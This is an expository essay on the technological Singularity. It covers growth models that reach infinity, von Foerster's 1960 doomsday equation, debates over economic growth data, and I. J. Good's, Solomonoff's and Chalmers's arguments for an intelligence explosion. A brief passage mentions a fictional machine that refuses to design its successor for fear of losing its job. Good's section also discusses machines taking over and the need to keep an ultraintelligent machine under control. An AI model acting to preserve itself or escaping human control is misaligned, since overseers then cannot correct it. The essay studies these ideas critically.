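# The Technological Singularity: its versions, their account of danger, and their critics

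## What "the Singularity" means

The technological singularity, which most writers call the Singularity, is a hypothetical break in human history caused by accelerating technology. In most accounts, the break comes when artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence, after which progress is too fast for people to follow and human affairs as we know them cannot continue. The Singularity thesis is the claim that such a break is coming. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience with his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*.

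In 2026 several heads of technology companies began to say that the Singularity was already happening. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, collects their statements. Elon Musk made the claim in January, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made it in July. In a letter to investors, the founders of the payments company Stripe wrote that the world had entered the Singularity on January 1, but they also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

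Two recent claims that the Singularity has begun use the word differently. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2026), uses it for a time when AI speeds up science and technology until humans struggle to keep pace. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Either could happen without the other. AI might transform chemistry while human engineers still design every new AI system, or AI systems might improve themselves so slowly that nobody outside the laboratory notices.

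### The mathematical sense, and four ways to grow

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops giving finite values. For example, as x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, 1/x climbs from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. Most take the infinity as a sign that the equations no longer describe nature there.

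Whether a growing quantity has a singularity depends on how strongly its growth feeds on itself. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ = 0, existing knowledge does not help, and growth is linear. If φ = 1, X′ is proportional to X, and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date; the hyperbolic column below uses φ = 2. S-shaped growth needs a different equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a constant and K is a ceiling, with growth slowing as X approaches K. All four quantities in the table start at 1 and at first grow by 0.1 a year.

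| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | no value | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.4 | no meaning | 5.1 |
| 50 | 6 | 148 | no meaning | 9.7 |

The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, so it doubles infinitely many times within ten years. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population has this form. The exponential quantity doubles every seven years and never becomes infinite, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense, though its curve can look vertical on a chart, depending on the axes. The S-shaped quantity stays close to the exponential one for about ten years, and an observer in year 5 with slightly noisy data could hardly tell them apart. It grows fastest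 near year 20, halfway to its ceiling, and then slows.

No real quantity becomes infinite, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think that progress literally will. He regretted that the word "singularity" has led some readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. An equation with a singularity may fit past data well for a time, then fail when something it omits becomes important. So a hyperbolic trend is a reason to expect growth to change character before the date at which the trend would become infinite, but it can't be used to predict whether the change will be a leap, a slowdown or a collapse.

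### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered discussions of history through an obituary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who also did early work on computers, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technological progress and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

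That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam did not date the conversation or separate von Neumann's words from his own. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point around which a function behaves far more wildly than 1/x does around zero. No one knows whether the two men meant it in that sense. Just before the sentence, Ulam reported von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less and that quite different things might occupy people's minds.

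Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the passage and adds that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later writers often call von Neumann the first to theorise the Singularity. They can fairly credit him with the idea that acceleration leads to a break, but the passage gives no evidence that he expected machines to cause it.

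### Three schools that do not agree

By 2007 the word had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a believer in one form of the thesis, complained of "Singularity paste". In an essay that year for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found, he divided the believers into three schools. He gave each a core claim, which is fairly modest, and a strong claim, which is much bolder.

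The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change speeds up because technology feeds on itself. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so people are wrong to expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as past ones did. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new inventions, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

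The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, beyond which no light can reach an outside observer. It holds that humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for a hundred thousand years, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be at least as intelligent as a being to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could foresee its moves would have to play at its level. But spectators who could not have guessed a single move could still predict that Deep Blue would beat them. Yudkowsky names Vinge as the school's advocate, but Vinge's own position was milder. In *Singularity*, a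 message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) claimed only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

The intelligence explosion school holds that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that produces greater intelligence will lead to still better technology of the same sort. In the strong version of this claim, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in all and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the hundredth round brings nearly 14,000 improvements. The strong version holds that this process will take intelligence far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky counts himself in this school, along with the British mathematician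 I. J. Good.

Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who takes Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The forecaster is predicting what the event horizon school considers unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over the work, which the explosion school denies. Those two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because anyone who says that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves up to the limits of physics is making a prediction about them. Evidence for one school can therefore count against another. A century of smooth exponential progress in computing supports Kurzweil's method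 but does little to show that an intelligence explosion is coming.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, listed nine meanings. Besides versions of the three above, they included a shift to a new form of social or biological organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and starts to slow. Yudkowsky had refused to count the inflexion point as a school because it is only a definition and nothing follows from it. Sandberg also noted that people who agree on a meaning may still disagree about whether one machine or small group pulls ahead or the whole economy speeds up together.

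People who work on AI safety still use the narrower term "intelligence explosion", but according to AISafety.info, an educational website, they now rarely use "singularity". Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

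### Other terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The boundary is loose, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) says that its own similar definition is not meant to be very precise. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff can become very fast without any sudden jump.

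In recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, an AI system helps improve the next one, which then does that work better. This need not end in a runaway, as the arithmetic above shows. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or what is good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential, so a disaster that leaves survivors can still qualify.

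Four movements or outlooks come up often in the history of the thesis. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, such as ageing. Rationalism here means the outlook of a community around the website LessWrong that is devoted to better reasoning and was early to worry about AI; it has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. People can hold any of these views and still believe the Singularity will never happen.

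### Reading the thesis as a narrative

Each version of the thesis makes claims about technology and also tells a story in which some force upsets the existing order, a crisis follows, and the audience has a part to play. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) examines what such stories assume, how well they fit current research, and what social and political consequences they have. The consequences matter because people who fund or regulate a technology act on some picture of where it is going. Scholars call such a picture a sociotechnical imaginary when a society shares it and finds it desirable. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), the Singularity thesis underlies many current narratives about existential risk from AI.

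Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that the dispute over AI's future is more about history and technological change than about the machines. People disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead we can sensibly predict, and how technology develops in the long run. The growth table partly supports this view. In year 5 the exponential and S-shaped figures agree to one decimal place, so choosing between them requires a view about whether growth has a ceiling. By year 20 the figures are far enough apart to tell by measurement which curve fits better.

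A narrative can be true or false. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and urging the government to act. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because of population growth, and he too urged action. The two warnings have much the same plot, so only evidence about physics and harvests could show which was right. The bomb existed within six years, but famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted never came.

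Five questions make the versions of the Singularity comparable:

- What drives the change? It may be technology in general, machines that design machines, or people who merge with their tools.
- When does it come? Some authors name a year, some a range, and some only a condition that must hold first.
- What is the danger? A society that cannot adapt in time faces a different problem from one that has lost control of a superintelligence.
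- How does the story end? Extinction, abundance and a merger of humans with machines are all on offer.
- What should people do? The advice may be to prepare, to hurry, to stop, or to solve some technical problem first.

The answers have to be consistent with each other. For instance, an author who thinks the world after the Singularity is absolutely unpredictable has no grounds for saying that one course of action now will make that world better than another.

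## Growth curves that reach infinity: Adams in 1909 and von Foerster in 1960

Half a century before Ulam wrote down von Neumann's remark, the American historian Henry Adams predicted a date for the break that accelerating progress would bring. Fisher and Severini count him among the forerunners whom most accounts of the Singularity overlook. In 1904 Adams noted that world coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840, and he generalised this into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He wrote that the human mind had always managed to react so far, "but it would need to jump".

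Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so Adams could not derive a date from coal. He derived one in his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* by extending his law to what he called Thought. He divided history into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about 17 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and Thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would take 20 years and four and a half, and the limit would come around 2025.

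The rule gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so if Adams had counted in months, he would have given the electric phase only five years. The series of phases never ends, because repeated square roots approach 1, so Adams had to stop it himself. His second date is close to those of later writers only by luck.

### The doomsday equation

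In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. The paper contains a true mathematical singularity. Von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. According to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), he had also trained as a magician.

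The simplest equation for a population N is dN/dt = rN, where r is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists often assume that r falls as N rises, because fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and growth then follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for people. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and better living conditions, and so a higher r. They set r = a·N^(1/k), where a and k are constants, which gives

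dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k)

This is the equation for knowledge from the previous section, with people in place of knowledge and φ = 1 + 1/k. Any positive k puts φ above 1 and produces a singularity. To find its date, divide both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrate. It turns out that N^(−1/k) falls by the same amount, a/k, every year. A positive quantity that falls at a steady rate must reach zero at some date t0, and when N^(−1/k) is zero, N is infinite. Solving for N gives

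N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where K = (k/a)^k is a scaling constant, unrelated to the ceiling of the S-curve.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.99. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. Since k is almost 1, φ is almost 2, as in the hyperbolic column of the growth table.

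In this solution, N doubles when (t0 − t)^k halves, which happens when the time remaining until t0 shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k), or about 2.01. Each doubling therefore takes just over half of the time left. In late 1960, with 66 years to go, a doubling would take 33 years. Ten years before t0 it would take five years, and at the end of 2025 about five months.

Run backwards, the formula gives a world population of 200,000 a million years ago and reaches a single person, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers at the time put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. Von Foerster and his co-authors offered this as entertainment, but it also shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data closely and still give absurd results outside that period.

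### How the forecast did

| Date | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Mid-1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Start of 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| November 2016 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | no value | 8.3 |

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. They pointed out, among other things, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop, a limit that the equation breaks in 2025. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would show the forecast to be unreliable faster than any forecast before it. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes his remark from Science magazine's retrospective. Dorn was wrong about the speed, since world population stayed close to the curve for more than thirty years.

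MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s. The growth rates explain the disagreement. World population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1 per cent a year (Roodman, 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), when the equation implied only 1.7 per cent. The actual population therefore ran ahead of the curve, by about an eighth in 1975. Then real growth slowed while the curve steepened. By 1993 the equation implied growth of 2.9 per cent a year, about twice the real rate. The totals matched that year because the curve was overtaking the actual population, whose growth had already diverged from it.

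The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. With t0 at the late end of the range, in 2032, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

### What people said when the day came

The fit allowed any date from 2021 to 2032, and 13 November was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead of overpopulation. The economist Javier Birchenall, in a passage that Slashdot quotes from Science, called the failed prediction a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

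Rocha (2026) objected in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster, with whom he had discussed the paper, meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data cannot predict a system able to regulate itself. Time's coverage supports this account. It reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. But in print von Foerster always kept up the pretense. He defended the paper earnestly in Science, and MacEachern found in von Foerster's archive that he had drafted a withering reply to one letter before learning that the letter, too, was a joke.

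Gibbs also quotes Cohen as saying that the equation made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. Growth in the equation depends only on N. MacEachern describes a letter from a reader who made a similar point within weeks, in November 1960. The woman, who lived in Nova Scotia and was pregnant again in middle age, told von Foerster that overpopulation would soon end if women could decide how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

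In the paper's closing pages, von Foerster and his coauthors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to keep births level with deaths. They estimated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. This happened without a global control mechanism. Coercion played a part, above all in China, but birth rates also fell in countries where no government forced anyone to have fewer children.

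Several people have since refitted the curve. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found that it matched the data before 2000 well if the singularity was moved to about 2040. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1/N against time, which gives a straight line falling to zero if growth is hyperbolic with k = 1. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, with slower growth before it, and linked the start of this period to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If extended, the line reaches zero in 2030, but the data after 2000 bend away from it.

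Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a smooth peak, also in 2030, of 8.23 billion people. That forecast already looks unlikely to hold. The United Nations count that DeGeurin cites was about 8.3 billion in October 2026. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the population is still growing, and in 2024 the United Nations expected growth to continue until the 2080s.

### From people to output

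The argument about coalitions is about people's combined ability to invent, which can keep growing even if births fall. Population is only a rough measure of that ability, so later authors used gross world product instead, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

The economist Robin Hanson was the first to study output over such long periods. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) distinguished two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's reluctance to wait for returns limits investment, while in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits it. Hanson thought the switch to the fast mode might come in about a century and a half. His better-known paper of 2000 divided history into hunting, farming and industry, each with a fixed doubling time and each growing more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. World output now doubles in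 about 20 years, so another step of that size would cut the doubling time to weeks. This forecast rests on only two earlier transitions, and the data for one of them are largely guesswork.

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating curve and added chance to it. His data run from an output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his model the growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is output. B is therefore φ − 1, and any B above 0 produces a singularity. B is about 1 in von Foerster's equation, while Roodman estimates it at 0.55 in his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

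With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it nine, and the infinite series of doublings about 41 years in total, ending around 2060. The full model also includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. Roodman fitted this model and got a median date of 2047 for output reaching infinity, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The simpler calculation gives a later date because it starts from recent growth, which has been slower than the model implies. He also calculated a 1 in 10^69 chance that output would never explode, but that figure is conditional on the model having the right form.

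Roodman showed that the acceleration follows from fairly ordinary economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If a generation's investment doubles the first three, output doubles. If it doubles technology too, each input also yields twice as much, and output quadruples. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, so in the next generation each stock grows from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models keep growth steady by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people spend on it, which leaves the source of new technology unexplained.

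He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to some date and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four data points since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. So the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. In another version he added natural resources that growth depletes, and output took off and then collapsed.

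### The dispute over the data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, disputed the claim that growth had been hyperbolic since the beginning of farming. The claim owes much to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. Garfinkel objected mainly that the early numbers are close to worthless. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He argued that a one-off shift around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

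In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel reported a regression on population data up to 1700. The exponent corresponding to B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth and excludes von Foerster's value. He gave this result little weight because it depended on the same poor data.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in reply that population growth must have sped up. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the preceding 10,000 years. With some 300 million people alive in the year 1, that implies only about 23,000 in 10,000 BCE, far below any usual estimate. But he conceded that the argument depends on the count for the year 1. If the population merely doubled between then and 1500, the same method gives hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible, and the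 evidence for early acceleration disappears.

Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, where the data are better, and a model with three separate modes has more parameters, so it should fit better anyway. Garfinkel answered that the centuries after 1500 might be a transition between modes. Potatoes and maize from the Americas, for example, fed a population surge in the Old World that had little to do with a long-run law.

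Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes and that the episodes may all be over. But he noted that Hanson's modes, if they continue, also lead to a singularity, because each new mode would arrive and run its course far faster than the last. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which uses accelerating growth in its case for an unusually important century, called the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

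Garfinkel seems to be right about the period before 1500, because nobody can recover the shape of a growth curve from numbers that may be wrong by half. That removes most of the support for a law spanning all of history, but growth still accelerated over the past five centuries and slowed at the end of them.

### What a good fit is worth

Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted both population and economic growth to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They read it as a sign that growth would change regime, and thought that humanity might already have entered the transition. For population, this reading has held up much better than the doomsday date, because growth slowed decades before the fitted singularity. The several fits that point to the middle of this century do not confirm one another, because they use overlapping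 data and equations that always produce a date.

A fitted growth curve is more useful with an explanation of why growth accelerated, because we can then check whether the cause is still at work. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, identifies a loop in which more output supports more people, and their ideas raise output again. Ideas get harder to find, so the loop needs a growing supply of people. The loop broke in rich countries in the late nineteenth century, when families began to get smaller as incomes rose. This would explain why growth has not sped up since about 1880. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the same theory accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of output per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years.

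On this account, growth could return to the old curve only if something replaced the missing people. Roodman thinks AI is the most likely replacement, because machines that do research could multiply as output grows, as people once did. Judging how well they would do research requires measurements of AI research itself, because the population and output figures come from before such machines existed.

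## I. J. Good's self-improving machine, 1965

If machines that do research could replace the missing people in Roodman's account, they could also do research on better machines. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) worked out where that might lead. During the Second World War he had broken German codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, and he was one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that intelligent machines would bring an "explosive development in science". Three years later he gave the argument its famous form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up two sentences, which contain four steps:

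1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two only if the machine is compared with individual designers. Large teams design computers, and a machine could outdo each of the thousand engineers who built it without matching all of them together. The fourth step has a bigger gap, because Good does not say how large each improvement would be or how soon it would come. Even if every machine can improve on the last, improvements that keep shrinking may add up to very little.

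Good considered some other difficulties. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. A machine in a science fiction story had refused to design its successor for fear of losing its job, but Good thought such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. In 1962 he had also wondered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling, and considered it "odds on" that there was none.

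In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the end of the century.

### A neural network with radio links

Most accounts of the 1965 paper leave out how Good meant to build the machine, although most of the paper is about this. Good (1959) had already written a report on the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would form new concepts without precise programming. Good's own machine would be a vast artificial neural network. By his count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, so he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. To connect so many parts, he suggested fitting artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers. The more accurately two neurons were tuned to each other, the stronger their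 connection would be.

A teacher would train the network much as one teaches a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. The machine would need to be fluent in ordinary language so that the teacher could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct the teacher. To explain how a network could hold meanings, Good adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a conscious thought is a large group of neurons active together. In Good's version, smaller groups stay active for some seconds after the thought ends, and two thoughts are associated through the smaller groups they share. The meaning of a statement would be the set of smaller groups it leaves active.

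Apart from the radios, much of this resembles how engineers build AI today, with large neural networks that run on parallel hardware and learn partly by reinforcement. Good wrote that the right settings for the network, and even the philosophy behind its design, would have to come from successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". If he was right, designing machines is only partly an intellectual activity, which makes the second step of the argument less secure. A cleverer designer may choose better experiments, but still has to pay for the equipment and wait for the results.

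### From survival to extinction

The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good gave no argument for this, but he wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He therefore valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, since people might instead become redundant.

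Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd, because a machine that can be trusted to answer that question is largely under control already. Good did not explain how to make it docile. In 1962 he had wanted a single machine under the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He supposed, half in jest, that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would hold a summit conference by satellite and join together.

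Good later became much gloomier. The film-maker James Barrat tells the story in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. When Good received a computing award in 1998, he wrote a biographical note for the ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In the note, Good described the paper's opening sentence as a product of the Cold War and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". Writing about himself in the third person, he said he thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

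Good's argument for the intelligence explosion had not changed, but his expectations of international rivalry had. The argument's four steps are compatible with either outcome because they don't specify the machines' goals. Barrat points out that people who quote the argument usually omit the condition that the machine be docile, though Vinge included it in 1993.

### Solomonoff's equations

Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff supplied the rates that it lacked. He had attended the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College where AI got its name, and he had invented a mathematical theory of prediction called algorithmic probability, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, compared machines with the whole community of computer scientists instead of with one clever person. His model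 has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, including its artificial members, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would add the equivalent of the entire human community in a year at the starting price.

The first equation says that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second says that computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff took it to double every four years with the human community alone, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. With twice as many researchers, it would double every two years. Combining the equations gives

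dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with φ = 2 in the notation of the growth table. The community becomes infinite in under five years if R = 1, in about 11 years if R = 0.1, and in about 21.5 years if R = 0.01. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent therefore delays this by only 17 years. The result depends mostly on the feedback in the second equation, which assumes that more researchers always mean proportionately faster progress.

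Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring the total down to about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity around 2036. He meant this date as an illustration, since the machines also needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anywhere from one year to 50.

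Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past gains had required radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. He still expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He worried that a century's worth of inventions might arrive in a single year, faster than society could absorb them. He hoped the machines would help by explaining each new technology and predicting its social effects.

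### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument so that sceptics would have to say which premise they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates the intelligence explosion from Solomonoff's "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones. Either could happen without the other. He then defines three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
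- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to create them.

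Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and a better version of one that produced AI would produce AI+. Some methods, such as brain simulation, can't be extended in this way. Simulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent, though researchers could run simulated brains at high speed and have them look for a better method.

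For the third premise, let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers argues that AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, that AI₂ can do the same, and so on until the gains add up to AI++. His argument relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

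Suppose that AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence and that the first machine is 10 per cent better than its creator. If every generation improves by another 10 per cent, the 49th passes the hundredfold mark. If each percentage gain is half the previous one, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent. Even if each gain is nine tenths of the one before, intelligence stays below three times the starting level, so a modest, steady decline in the percentage gains is enough to prevent the explosion.

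Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. His main evidence against them is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But this example compares two people at one point on the scale, and designing a computer is different from designing a better designer. The comparison does not show that returns hold up through dozens of generations, and this gap is the main objection to Chalmers in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022).

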